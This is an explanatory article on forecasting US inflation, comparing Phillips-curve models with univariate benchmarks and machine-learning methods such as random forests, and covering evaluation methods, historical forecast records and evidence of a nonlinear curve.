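# Forecasting US inflation: machine learning against the Phillips curve

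## What is being forecast, and what is a Phillips curve?

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises. Employers, landlords and lenders fix wages, rents and debts in dollars, often for years ahead, and *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason for wanting good forecasts of inflation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also needs good forecasts because its interest rates take many months to affect prices, so it has to set them based on the inflation it expects.

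The Phillips curve has been the standard equation for forecasting inflation since the 1960s. It forecasts inflation from expected or past inflation and from slack, the amount of unused capacity in the economy, which economists usually measure with the unemployment rate. Since the 2000s, and mostly since 2019, researchers have also tried machine-learning models, including neural networks and random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees. These models can use a hundred or more economic series, and researchers don't have to specify the shape of the relationship beforehand. Whether they forecast US inflation better than a Phillips curve depends a good deal on which inflation rate they forecast, how far ahead, and which simple model the researcher chose for comparison.

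### Which inflation rate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the consumer price index (CPI). According to its monthly release, *Consumer Price Index* (2026), the agency uses prices from about 6,000 housing units and 22,000 shops, hospitals and other establishments in 75 urban areas, and weights each item by its importance in consumers' spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers a wider range of spending, including medical care that employers and government programmes buy for households, and gives housing less weight. The Federal Reserve prefers the PCE index and uses it to define its 2% inflation target.

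Headline inflation covers every item in a price index. Core inflation leaves out food and energy because their prices rise and fall more sharply and more often than the rest, which makes the underlying trend harder to see (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Personal Consumption Expenditures Price Index, Excluding Food and Energy*, 2026).

The measures can differ by a lot. In September 2026, core CPI inflation over twelve months was 2.6% (Solberg, 2026, *September CPI Report Shows Inflation at a 3.7% Annual Rate*), while core PCE inflation was 3.1% (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October*). A forecast of "core inflation of 2.9%" would have been too high for the CPI and too low for the PCE index.

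Forecasters also choose between monthly and twelve-month rates. The CPI stood at 336.940 in September 2026 and 337.511 in October, a rise of 0.17%. After the Bureau of Labor Statistics removed the usual seasonal pattern, the October rise came to 0.4%. These are the seasonally adjusted monthly changes for the seven months to October:

| Month, 2026 | Headline CPI (%) | Core CPI (%) |
|---|---|---|
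| April | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| May | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| June | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| July | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| August | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| September | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| October | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The monthly changes in the headline column range from −0.4% to 0.6%. At those rates, prices would fall by 4.7% or rise by 7.4% over a year. Sampling error explains little of this range, since the agency puts the standard error of a monthly change at 0.04 percentage points. Most of the movement comes from energy prices, which fell 5.7% in June and rose 5.2% in September.

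The twelve-month rate moved much less. It was 4.2% in May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for that month, and CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026) gives 3.4% for August and 3.7% for September. The reason is arithmetic. Write Pₜ for the index in month t. The twelve-month rate is

πₜ = 100 × (Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁₂ − 1)

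and it is very nearly the sum of the last twelve monthly changes. Each new month adds one change and drops one; the other eleven stay. In September a rise of 0.6 came in and the rate went up by 0.3, so the month that dropped out, September 2025, must have had a rise of about 0.3.

Twelve-month inflation can look predictable simply because neighbouring rates share eleven months of data. If monthly changes were independent noise, two neighbouring twelve-month rates would still have a correlation of 11/12, or 0.92. The average over twelve months would also have a standard deviation only 29% as large as a single month's (one over the square root of twelve). Medeiros and colleagues point out that inflation accumulated over several months is by construction much more persistent than the monthly figures.

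This changes the meaning of the horizon, which is how many months or quarters ahead a forecast is for. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, forecast the twelve-month CPI rate three, six and twelve months ahead. At three months, nine of the twelve monthly changes in the target have already happened when the forecast is made. At six months half of them have, and at twelve months none. Madeiros and colleagues instead forecast inflation in a single future month, up to a year away, and total inflation over the next three, six or twelve months. So a column of results labelled "h = 3" can refer to quite different problems in different papers.

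The CPI also has no index for most items in October 2025, because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices that month. It therefore could not publish a twelve-month CPI rate for October 2026, or monthly changes for October and November 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis imputed the missing prices, so its *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) reports twelve-month rates of 3.8% for the PCE index and 3.3% for core. Anyone who fits a model to monthly CPI data now has to decide how to fill the gap.

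### Building a Phillips curve

In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that wages in the United Kingdom had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow then extended the idea to US data and to prices, as Stock and Watson (2012), in *Inflation Forecasting*, recount. In its simplest form the relationship is

inflation = a − β × unemployment

where β is a positive number. When few people are out of work, firms compete for staff, wages rise, and firms pass some of the cost on to customers.

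That version treats the trade-off as permanent, so a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting a fixed amount of inflation. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that it could not, because workers and firms who come to expect inflation build it into the next round of wages and prices. Following their argument, economists add expected inflation to the right-hand side of the equation and replace unemployment with the unemployment gap, the unemployment rate u minus the rate consistent with steady inflation, u*. They call u* the natural rate, or the NAIRU.

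inflation = expected inflation − β × (u − u*)

When unemployment equals the natural rate, inflation matches what people expected. If unemployment is instead one point below the natural rate, β is 0.5, and people expect next year's inflation to equal this year's, then inflation of 2% becomes 2.5%, then 3%, then 3.5%, and keeps rising for as long as the gap stays open. Economists call this the accelerationist Phillips curve, and it is why forecasting equations so often use past inflation in place of expected inflation.

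Prices also jump for reasons unrelated to the labour market. US energy prices rose 10.9% in the single month of March 2026. A supply shock like that can push inflation up while unemployment stays where it is, or rises. So the full equation has one more term:

inflation = expected inflation − β × (u − u*) + supply shock

A forecaster cannot use it in quite this form, since it explains inflation with things that happen at the same time. The forecasting version puts future inflation on the left and only what is known today on the right:

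πₜ₊ₕ = a + b × πₜ + c × (uₜ − u*ₜ) + error

Here h is the horizon, πₜ is current inflation, and a, b and c are numbers that the forecaster estimates from past data by minimizing the squared errors. In theory, c should be negative. The error includes future supply shocks because nobody knows them yet. Agyekum and Obese use this equation and call it accelerationist, although a strictly accelerationist curve would fix b at one, and they estimate it.

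A worked example, with invented but reasonable coefficients: let h be twelve months, a = 0.6, b = 0.7 and c = −0.4. Inflation is 3.7%. Unemployment is 4.0% and the forecaster judges the natural rate to be 4.5%, so the gap is −0.5. Then

forecast = 0.6 + 0.7 × 3.7 − 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.6 + 2.59 + 0.20 = 3.39%

Most of the forecast comes from current inflation. Because b is below one, the equation also pulls inflation back towards a resting point, which is 0.6 / (1 − 0.7) = 2% when the gap is zero. Slack adds only 0.2 points, and that contribution depends on the natural rate, which nobody can observe. If the forecaster had put the natural rate half a point lower, at 4.0%, the gap would be zero and the forecast would be 3.19%.

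Statistical agencies publish the inflation rate and the unemployment rate every month, but the natural rate has to be estimated, and the result depends on the method. Agyekum and Obese use the average unemployment rate over the previous five years. This method is simple and uses no information from the future, but a recession affects the estimate for years afterwards. If unemployment is 8% in a recession year and then 4% for four years, the five-year average is 4.8%. The gap is therefore −0.8, which means a tight labour market in the equation, even though unemployment has been constant for four years.

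Some forecasters instead measure slack by the output gap, the percentage difference between actual gross domestic product (GDP) and potential GDP, which is what the economy could produce at normal use of its workers and machines. Potential GDP can't be observed either, and agencies revise actual GDP for years after its first release.

Expected inflation is also hard to measure. The simplest proxy is past inflation. Surveys are the most direct measure, and US work usually uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. A third option is an estimate of trend inflation, the slow-moving part that remains after temporary noise is removed. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π**, notes that economists define this trend in several ways. Some mean the part of today's inflation that will last, some the most accurate forecast for the next few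 years, and some whatever people expect in the long run, so their estimates can differ.

### Forecasts that ignore slack

Three simple models are the benchmarks in most of this literature. All are univariate, meaning they use only past inflation.

The random walk forecast is that future inflation will equal recent inflation, where "recent" can mean the last month or the last twelve months. Madeiros and colleagues use the last month's rate to forecast any single future month, and the total over the last h months to forecast the total over the next h. Agyekum and Obese carry forward the current twelve-month rate. In September 2026, the twelve-month version forecasts 3.7% inflation over the next year. Repeating September's monthly rise twelve times gives 7.4%, and the same calculation in June would have forecast a fall in prices. The one-month version is a weak benchmark for forecasts of a year's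 inflation, so beating it is little evidence that a model forecasts well.

An autoregression is a linear equation in past values of inflation:

forecast of πₜ₊ₕ = φ₀ + φ₁ πₜ + φ₂ πₜ₋₁ + … + φₚ πₜ₋ₚ₊₁

Medeiros and colleagues estimate a separate autoregression for each horizon and choose the number of lags, p, using a statistical criterion that penalises each extra term. With one lag, the autoregression is the forecasting Phillips curve without the unemployment gap. This makes it the most informative benchmark for a Phillips curve, because any difference in accuracy between the two comes from the unemployment gap.

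The third model is the unobserved-components model with stochastic volatility, or UC-SV, from James Stock and Mark Watson. It splits each month's inflation into a trend τ and temporary noise:

πₜ = τₜ + (noise in month t)

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + (change in trend in month t)

Both the noise and the changes in trend are random with an average of zero, so the best forecast for every horizon is the latest estimate of the trend. The model's distinctive feature is that the typical size of these random terms drifts over time. In quiet years with a settled trend, the model attributes most of a surprise in monthly inflation to noise. When the trend has been moving, the same surprise changes the estimated trend much more. If the estimated trend is 0.2% a month and inflation is 0.6%, assigning a tenth of the surprise to the trend raises the forecast for all later months to 0.24%, while assigning six tenths raises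 it to 0.44%. With no noise, UC-SV becomes the one-month random walk.

Papers define the unobserved components model with stochastic volatility (UC-SV) differently. Montes-Galdón describes the standard version, in which the volatility of both the trend and the noise varies over time. Medeiros and colleagues let only the volatility of the noise vary.

None of these three contains unemployment or any other measure of slack. The comparison by Medeiros and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model beats all three, does not include a Phillips curve, so the model may or may not beat one.

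### How a forecasting contest runs

A flexible enough model can fit any stretch of history almost perfectly, noise included, so a close fit to the past proves little. Researchers instead judge forecasts out-of-sample, on months the model had not seen when they fitted it. The contest replays history:

1. Choose a starting month and hide everything after it.
2. Fit each model on the data that remain.
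3. Forecast inflation h months ahead and store the forecast.
4. Move forward one month, fit again, forecast again, and carry on to the end of the data.
5. Compare the stored forecasts with what happened.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Fitting a model to predict inflation twelve months ahead requires past examples with known outcomes, and the most recent of these began twelve months ago. Conditions observed since then can be used as input for the forecast but not for fitting.

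Forecast comparisons differ in how much past data they use to fit the models. Agyekum and Obese use an expanding window, which starts with at least 60 months and grows by one month each time. This yields 204 to 208 forecasts, depending on the horizon, with the first made for early 2007. Madeiros and colleagues use a rolling window, which drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one. Its length is a little under 30 years for the forecasts of 1990 to 2000 and about 40 years for those of 2001 to 2015. They chose a rolling window partly to limit the effect of outliers and of changes in how the economy works, but it leaves less data for fitting, and flexible models need a lot.

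The usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. The RMSE ratio divides a model's RMSE by a benchmark's, so a value below one means the model was more accurate. Suppose inflation was 3.0%, then 3.5%, 4.0% and 3.0% over the next three periods. A random walk that always repeats the latest figure makes errors of 0.5, 0.5 and −1.0. The squares average 0.5, so the RMSE is 0.71. If another model makes errors of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.5, its RMSE is 0.41, and its ratio to the random walk is 0.58.

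Two thirds of the random walk's squared error in that example comes from one period, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. A few months with large misses can likewise decide which model wins a real comparison. It also matters whether a paper reports mean squared error or its root (RMSE), because a 30% cut in mean squared error is only a 16% cut in RMSE, a ratio of 0.84.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than anything about the model. In Agyekum and Obese's twelve-month forecasts, made with the data as they stood at the time of each forecast, the random forest had an RMSE of 1.91 percentage points, the Phillips curve 1.94, and the random walk 2.14. The forest's RMSE was 0.89 times the random walk's, a gain of 11%, but 0.98 times the Phillips curve's.

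A ratio of 0.98 might be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between two models' squared errors at each forecast date and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would produce. Its estimate of how much that average varies by chance has to allow for overlap, because the errors of year-ahead forecasts made a month apart reflect most of the same surprises.

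## How well have Phillips curves forecast US inflation?

Forecasters regarded the Phillips curve highly in the 1990s. Alan Blinder, when vice chair of the Federal Reserve Board, called it the "clean little secret" of empirical macroeconomics. In *Forecasting Inflation*, Stock and Watson (1999) tested the curve with twelve-month forecasts for 1970 to 1996, re-estimating the equation every month on the data up to that point.

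Their equation predicts the change in inflation from the unemployment rate and past changes in inflation. It uses unemployment itself instead of the unemployment gap. This makes no difference if the natural rate is constant, because the estimated intercept absorbs the natural rate. They left out supply shocks. Food and energy prices help explain inflation after the fact, but for much of the period there was too little data to estimate their effect well, and including them made the forecasts worse.

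Unemployment is only one sign of how busy an economy is, so Stock and Watson tried 189 other series in its place, one at a time. They also built an index from the common movement of 61 measures of real activity, such as output, sales, employment and housing starts. The abstract of the journal version, *Forecasting inflation* (1999), gives the number of measures in the index as 168. The table shows each forecast's RMSE relative to that of the unemployment Phillips curve, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error ratio that Stock and Watson report.

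| Forecast | CPI, 1970–83 | CPI, 1984–96 | PCE, 1970–83 | PCE, 1984–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in inflation | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 1.67 |
| Autoregression | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Phillips curve with capacity utilisation | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Phillips curve with the activity index | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The unemployment curve beat the autoregression by a wide margin only for CPI inflation before 1984. The activity index did better than both in every column. Interest rates, the money supply and commodity prices mostly did worse than unemployment, although economic theory suggests they should help. Stock and Watson concluded that a Phillips curve with a broad measure of activity gave the most reliable forecasts of any model they tried.

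The first row of the table makes the Phillips curve look better than it was, because the no-change forecast in Stock and Watson's equation is the one-month random walk, a weak benchmark for inflation over a year.

### A better naive forecast

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, replaced that benchmark with a steadier one, the naive forecast that inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the last four. None of the three kinds of Phillips curve they tested over 1984–1999 was more accurate.

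Douglas Clement, a writer at the Minneapolis Fed, describes the three curves in *The Magic's Gone* (2001). The first is a textbook curve, in which the change in inflation depends only on unemployment over the previous year. The second adds past values of unemployment and inflation. The third replaces unemployment with an index of 85 activity indicators, much like Stock and Watson's. By Clement's account, the naive forecast was 88% more accurate than the first curve, about as accurate as the second, and at least 4% more accurate than the third.

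Atkeson and Ohanian also varied the price index and the number of lags, which gave 264 versions of the curve. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, a survey of fifteen years of this research, Stock and Watson (2008) report that the versions' RMSEs ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the naive forecast, which assumes no change in inflation.

The textbook curve did badly because its slope had changed. In data for 1960–1983, an unemployment rate of 4% went with a rise in inflation of about one percentage point over the next year. In data for 1984–1999, the rise was about a quarter of a point. A forecaster using the earlier slope would have kept predicting a surge in inflation in the late 1990s, when unemployment was low but inflation stayed low too. Stock and Watson attributed part of this to fast productivity growth, which held prices down but did not show up in the statistics of the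 time.

Atkeson and Ohanian also checked the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for each meeting on interest rates and keep secret for several years. For 1984–1996, its errors were 1.01 times as large as the naive forecast's. They concluded that economists should stop searching for a better Phillips curve for forecasting.

That advice was based on sixteen calm years. The survey describes a 2002 study by Fisher, Liu and Zhou that extended the comparison to earlier years and found that Phillips curves beat the same naive forecast in 1977–1984 and, for PCE inflation, in 1993–2000 as well. They also found that curves using an activity index predicted the direction of change correctly 60–70% of the time, whereas Atkeson and Ohanian had found the curves no better than a coin flip.

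### Smaller errors, less skill

Stock and Watson offered an explanation in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007). Inflation had become easier to forecast in the sense that errors were smaller. The RMSE of their 1999 unemployment curve for CPI inflation fell from 2.4 percentage points in 1970–83 to 1.4 in 1984–96. But the errors of simple univariate forecasts fell further, so the curve's advantage disappeared.

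Their UC-SV model accounts for this by assigning a larger share of each quarter's surprise in inflation to the trend when the trend has been moving. Stock and Watson's estimates imply a share of about 0.75 for the years up to 1983 and about 0.35 for the next two decades.

These shares explain why the four-quarter naive forecast was so good after 1984. With a share of 0.35, the UC-SV forecast is a weighted average of past inflation that gives the latest four quarters weights of 0.35, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10. The naive forecast is fairly similar, with a weight of 0.25 on each. With a share of 0.75, the latest quarter has a weight of 0.75, and a four-quarter average is out of date.

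The same numbers show how a useful predictor can lose its value. For illustration, set the variance of the quarterly noise to 1 in both periods. The shares then imply that the variance of the quarterly change in trend was 2.25 in the first period and 0.19 in the second. The expected squared error of a forecast of the next four quarters' average inflation has three parts:

| Squared error from | To 1983 | From 1984 |
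|---|---|---|
| Not knowing today's trend exactly | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| The trend moving during the year | 4.22 | 0.35 |
| Noise in the year's average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 5.22 | 0.95 |
| RMSE | 2.28 | 0.98 |

Suppose slack lets a forecaster predict a quarter of the trend's movement in both periods. The total falls to 4.16 in the first and 0.87 in the second, for RMSE ratios of 0.89 and 0.95. If errors in estimating the Phillips curve's coefficients add 0.1 to each total, the ratios become 0.90 and 1.01. The Phillips curve then beats the univariate forecast by 10% in the first period but loses to it in the second, even though slack is equally informative about the trend in both, because the trend moved so little after 1984.

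### Episodes

For their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson also ran 157 models and 35 combinations of models on the same quarterly data, for five measures of inflation, with UC-SV as the benchmark. These are some of their results for CPI inflation over the next four quarters. The last three columns show the ratio of each RMSE to that of UC-SV.

| Period | RMSE of UC-SV | Autoregression | Four-quarter naive forecast | Unemployment Phillips curve |
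|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1976 | 1.99 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 1977–1984 | 2.35 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 1985–1992 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1993–2000 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

The Phillips curve was the most accurate of the four until 1992, but after that it was much less accurate than UC-SV. In 2001–2007 its errors were 2% smaller than the autoregression's and 36% larger than UC-SV's, so a researcher who compared it only with the autoregression could have reported a small improvement. Changing the measure of slack did not help much, because most other measures of activity forecast well or badly in the same periods as the unemployment rate.

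Within these periods, Phillips curves did well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, and badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. Stock and Watson plotted their relative accuracy against the unemployment gap and found that the curves beat UC-SV by a good margin when unemployment was more than 1.5 points above or below the natural rate, while UC-SV was better nearer the natural rate. This is plausible because, with a coefficient of −0.4 on the gap, a gap of three points changes the forecast by 1.2 points, but a gap of 0.3 points changes it by only 0.12 points, which the error in estimating the coefficient can easily outweigh.

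A forecaster could not have applied this rule at the time, though, because Stock and Watson used data from later years to help measure the gap for this plot. The size of a gap is often clear only afterwards. They called the pattern suggestive and left the formal tests to others.

Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2018), in *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, ran such tests. On average, their Phillips curves forecast worse than univariate models, in some cases by a statistically significant margin. The curves did better when the economy was weak and worse when it was strong. This agrees with Stock and Watson's 2008 survey about slumps but not about booms, for which the survey had few observations. It may also mean that the relationship is not linear.

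### Forecasts from people

Surveys of professional forecasters have been the most consistently accurate. Stock and Watson's review reports a 2007 comparison by Ang, Bekaert and Wei, in which survey forecasts for 1985–2002 nearly always beat the best univariate model, while ten versions of the Phillips curve did not. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright later compared 17 broad types of model in *Forecasting Inflation* (2013). According to *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026), only judgement-based forecasts reliably beat a univariate benchmark in that comparison: the Blue Chip survey of business economists, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Greenbook. Atkeson and Ohanian had judged the Greenbook less favourably.

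Even so, the surveys cut the naive forecast's RMSE by less than 20% up to four quarters ahead. Ang and colleagues suggested that professionals notice a shift in how the economy works before it shows up in a regression, which needs enough new data to outweigh the old. This may explain part of the surveys' advantage.

Faust and Wright also stressed the level to which a model expects inflation to return. An autoregression with a fixed average, fitted to data that include the 1970s, pulls its forecasts up towards a rate that had long stopped being normal. Models did better with a local mean, a slowly moving level that forecasters can estimate from surveys of long-run expectations. Diron and Mojon (2008), whose result Stock and Watson report, tried the simplest version, a constant forecast of 2%, for core PCE inflation in 1995–2007. It was more accurate eight quarters ahead than either the autoregression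 or the four-quarter naive forecast, but the naive forecast was best at four quarters. However, they chose 2% in hindsight, and the Federal Reserve did not announce a 2% target until 2012.

### Can a true curve forecast badly?

Defenders of the Phillips curve reply that this record is weak evidence on whether slack affects inflation, because good monetary policy hides the effect in the data. Suppose that in the previous section's Phillips curve with a supply shock, β, the effect of a one-point unemployment gap, is 0.5.

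Monetary policy can make the Phillips curve look flat when it isn't. Suppose people expect inflation of 2%, and each point of unemployment above the natural rate lowers inflation by half a point. The Federal Reserve foresees a supply shock that would add half a point to inflation, so it raises interest rates until unemployment is one point above the natural rate, and inflation is 2%. The next year it foresees a shock of minus half a point and lets unemployment fall one point below the natural rate, and inflation is again 2%. An economist who compares the two years finds unemployment two points apart and inflation the same, and estimates a slope of zero, although the true slope is 0.5. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro make a more general version of this argument in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019).

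Policy can also change the curve by changing what people expect. In a 2002 Economic Letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco gives this as one reason the curve is unstable, along with changes in productivity and demographic shifts that move the natural rate.

If this argument is right, the Phillips curve can hold and still not improve forecasts. As long as the Federal Reserve offsets the shocks it can foresee, unemployment carries no information about next year's inflation, and a model without it will forecast as well. The argument also implies that the curve should forecast best when policy is failing or when shocks are too big to offset. That fits the 1970s, the early 1980s and the large unemployment gaps in Stock and Watson's plot. But a curve that had become flatter would produce much the same record after 1984, so forecast errors alone can't show which explanation is right.

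Another defence of the Phillips curve is that forecasters measure slack badly, and there is direct evidence for this. Stock and Watson's survey describes a 2005 study by Orphanides and van Norden, who compared output gaps estimated with hindsight to the gaps a forecaster could have calculated at the time. Curves with the hindsight gaps fitted past inflation well. With the gaps available at the time, the curves beat an autoregression before 1983 but not in 1984–2002. Because the intercept absorbs constant errors, measurement errors harm the forecasts only when they change over time, for example when economists are slow to see that the natural rate has fallen.

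Headline and core inflation may be poor targets too. Stock and Watson (2019), in *Slack and Cyclically Sensitive Inflation*, looked at the components of inflation separately. Some had strong and stable correlations with real activity, mostly those with prices that are well measured and set in US markets. Correlations were weak or unstable for components with prices that are hard to measure or depend on world markets. A Phillips curve for total inflation combines both groups, so movements in the second can hide a real effect of slack on the first.

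Chance may also explain some of the Phillips curve's failures, and some of its successes, because year-ahead forecasts overlap and the sample is therefore smaller than it looks. Clark and McCracken (2006) studied forecasts for 1990–2003, a period with only 14 non-overlapping years. They concluded that much of the poor performance of Phillips curves with real-time output gaps could be due to chance, even if the curve was stable, but they also found signs that the coefficients on the gap had changed.

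### A curve with fewer coefficients

Bargman and colleagues try to repair the Phillips curve by simplifying it. They treat unemployment, the output gap, oil prices and inflation expectations as imperfect measures of the overall pressure on prices, which nobody observes directly. They therefore combine these predictors into a single index and let only that index affect inflation.

A standard curve with three predictors and eight quarterly lags of each has 25 coefficients, counting the intercept. The latent-variable version has only 12: three weights that set how much each predictor counts in the index, eight coefficients for the index's effect after one to eight quarters, and the intercept. The method fixes the weights and finds the best lag coefficients by least squares, then fixes the lag coefficients and finds the best weights, and repeats until neither changes. It assumes that all the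 predictors act on inflation with the same delay. Stock and Watson's 1999 activity index also condensed many series into one, but they built it from the movements the series shared, without regard to inflation, whereas the latent-variable method chooses the weights that fit inflation best.

The test used quarterly core PCE inflation data from 1983 to early 2025, with forecasts starting no earlier than 1999 and vintage data where available. The authors combined measures of activity with subsets of control variables such as expectations, oil prices and financial conditions, which gave 3,968 specifications. They didn't try to pick good ones because they wanted to see how an untuned Phillips curve performs. For each specification, they compared the latent-variable version and a standard version with seven univariate benchmarks, up to eight quarters ahead. The table shows the share of specifications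 that beat all seven.

| Quarters ahead | Standard Phillips curve (%) | Latent-variable Phillips curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 45 |

The improvement over the standard curve is large at these horizons, which matter most to central banks. One or two quarters ahead, the standard curve was usually better than the latent-variable one, and the univariate models were generally better than both. The 45% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the specifications share many predictors and all forecast the same few quarters. They therefore tend to succeed or fail together, and one favourable episode can improve the results of hundreds of them. The most accurate specifications did fairly well in the inflation surge of 2021–2023 and less consistently in other years.

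The gains were also small. When the test allowed for moving-average errors, no specification beat the main univariate benchmark at the 5% significance level. At most about 3% did so at a lenient 25% level, and a similarly small share had a mean squared error at least 10% lower than the benchmark's. The benchmark was a moving-average model for changes in inflation, which is the same forecasting rule as UC-SV when the volatilities are constant.

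## What might a linear Phillips curve miss?

Nearly all the Phillips curves in those comparisons were linear. In a linear equation, one more point of unemployment changes the inflation forecast by the same amount whether unemployment is 3% or 9%, whether energy prices are rising or falling, and whether the year is 1975 or 2015. The forecaster also has to treat a rough measure of slack as exact. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a more flexible model, or one with more predictors, could in principle forecast better. The inflation surge of 2021–2023 persuaded some economists that the curve is strongly nonlinear. Others think a flat, linear curve explains the surge well enough, as long as it includes the right measure of expected inflation.

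### Tight labour markets

Phillips's original curve was not a straight line. Benigno and Eggertsson (2023), in *It's Baaack*, give the equation he fitted to British data for 1861–1913, where u is the unemployment rate:

wage inflation = −0.9 + 9.636 / u^1.394

On Phillips's curve, a rise in unemployment from 2% to 3% lowers wage growth by 1.6 percentage points, while a rise from 6% to 7% lowers it by less than 0.2. Phillips argued that when few people are unemployed, employers compete for workers and bid wages up quickly. When many are unemployed, workers are still reluctant to accept less than the going wage, so wages fall only slowly.

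Benigno and Eggertsson apply the same idea to prices. They measure slack by labour market tightness, which is job vacancies per unemployed worker, and call the market short of labour when tightness is above one. They regress quarterly core CPI inflation on the logarithm of tightness, the previous quarter's inflation, expected inflation and an index of supply shocks, and let the slope change when tightness reaches one. The table shows how much a doubling of tightness adds to annualised inflation, calculated from their coefficients.

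| Data used | Tightness rises from 0.5 to 1 | Tightness rises from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2022 | 0.15 points | 2.9 points |
| 2008–2022 | 0.34 points | 3.3 points |

The effects in the middle column are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Between late 2020 and the second quarter of 2022, tightness rose from 0.46 to 1.9 and core inflation rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. Tightness accounts for 0.9 percentage points of that rise in inflation with a single slope, and about 2.8 with the kink.

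Benigno and Eggertsson also fitted the equation without a kink to data from 2008 to early 2021. It forecast inflation of about 2% for the next six quarters, and so missed the surge. The kinked curve followed the surge much more closely, but they had fitted it to data that included those quarters, so it was not forecasting them.

Michaillat and Saez explain the bend differently in *Beveridgean Phillips Curve* (2024, revised September 2026). In their model, inflation is roughly linear in tightness, and the bend comes from the relationship between tightness and unemployment. Unemployment falls when vacancies rise, a relationship called the Beveridge curve, and in US data the product of the two rates stays roughly constant for long periods.

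At the 2022 peak, tightness was 2, with unemployment of 3.5% and a vacancy rate of 7%. Along a fixed Beveridge curve, lowering tightness from 2 to 1 raises unemployment by about 1.5 points, to about 5%. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises unemployment by another 2 points, to 7%. If inflation is proportional to tightness, each added point of unemployment therefore reduces inflation nearly three times as much in the first step as in the second.

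If so, forecasters would need a nonlinear model if they used the unemployment rate, but not if they used vacancies per jobseeker (tightness). Benigno and Eggertsson, however, find a kink in the relationship between inflation and tightness itself. Their use of logarithms explains part of the difference in slope. If inflation is linear in tightness, going from 1 to 2 has twice the effect of going from 0.5 to 1, although both are the same change in logarithms. Their estimated slopes above and below the kink differ by much more than a factor of two, and they report that the kink remains without logarithms. But the slope below the kink is estimated so imprecisely that the ratio between the slopes is very uncertain.

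Other evidence also suggests that the Phillips curve bends. Michaillat and Saez cite two studies, by Babb and Detmeister and by Smith, Timmermann and Wright, which found that US inflation responds much more to unemployment when the rate is below 4.2% than when it is above. The pandemic years show the same pattern. In the second quarter of 2020, unemployment was 6.4 points above Michaillat and Saez's estimate of the full-employment rate, but PCE inflation was only 1.4 points below the Federal Reserve's target. Two years later, unemployment was 1.5 points below the full-employment rate and inflation was 4.9 points above target.

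Estimates of a single equation depend on what the researcher assumes about cause and effect, for example that inflation does not affect tightness within the same quarter. Duffy and Mavroeidis (2026), in *Identification in (Endogenously) Nonlinear SVARs Is Easier Than You Think*, avoid this problem by modelling tightness and inflation together. They prove that a system that is linear under one such assumption is linear under all of them, so one test is enough. The test rejected linearity at the 1% level for 1960–2024 and 2008–2024. Under Benigno and Eggertsson's assumption, the estimated slope since 2008 is 3.8 when tightness is below one and 16.9 when it is above one.

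Duffy and Mavroeidis point out that this shows the two-variable system is nonlinear but does not prove that the Phillips curve within it is. The system also has no measure of expected inflation. If expectations rose during the labour shortage for some other reason, the estimated curve would be steeper even if the true slope had not changed.

### A kink that the model has not seen

Suppose x measures tightness, with zero as its normal level, and inflation follows a kinked curve:

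inflation = 2 + 0.2x when x is zero or below

inflation = 2 + 1.5x when x is above zero

A forecaster has data for five slack years, in which x was −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Inflation was 1.2%, 1.4%, 1.6%, 1.8% and 2.0%. A straight line fits these years perfectly. When x rises to 2, the line gives a forecast of 2.4%, but inflation turns out to be 5%.

A more flexible model would not have helped. A decision tree sorts past years into groups with similar conditions and forecasts the average inflation of the group that the new year falls into. A year with x = 2 falls into the group that contains x = 0, so the tree forecasts 2.0% at most. A random forest averages many trees, so it can't forecast more than 2.0% either. Both do slightly worse than the straight line, which continues upwards.

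The data now include one tight year, with x = 1 and inflation of 3.5%. The table compares the forecasts for x = 2, where the correct answer is still 5%. The tree can put the tight year in its own group.

| Model | Fitted to the five slack years | Fitted with the tight year added |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Decision tree | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Kinked curve, with the kink known to be at zero | No estimate above zero | 5.0% |

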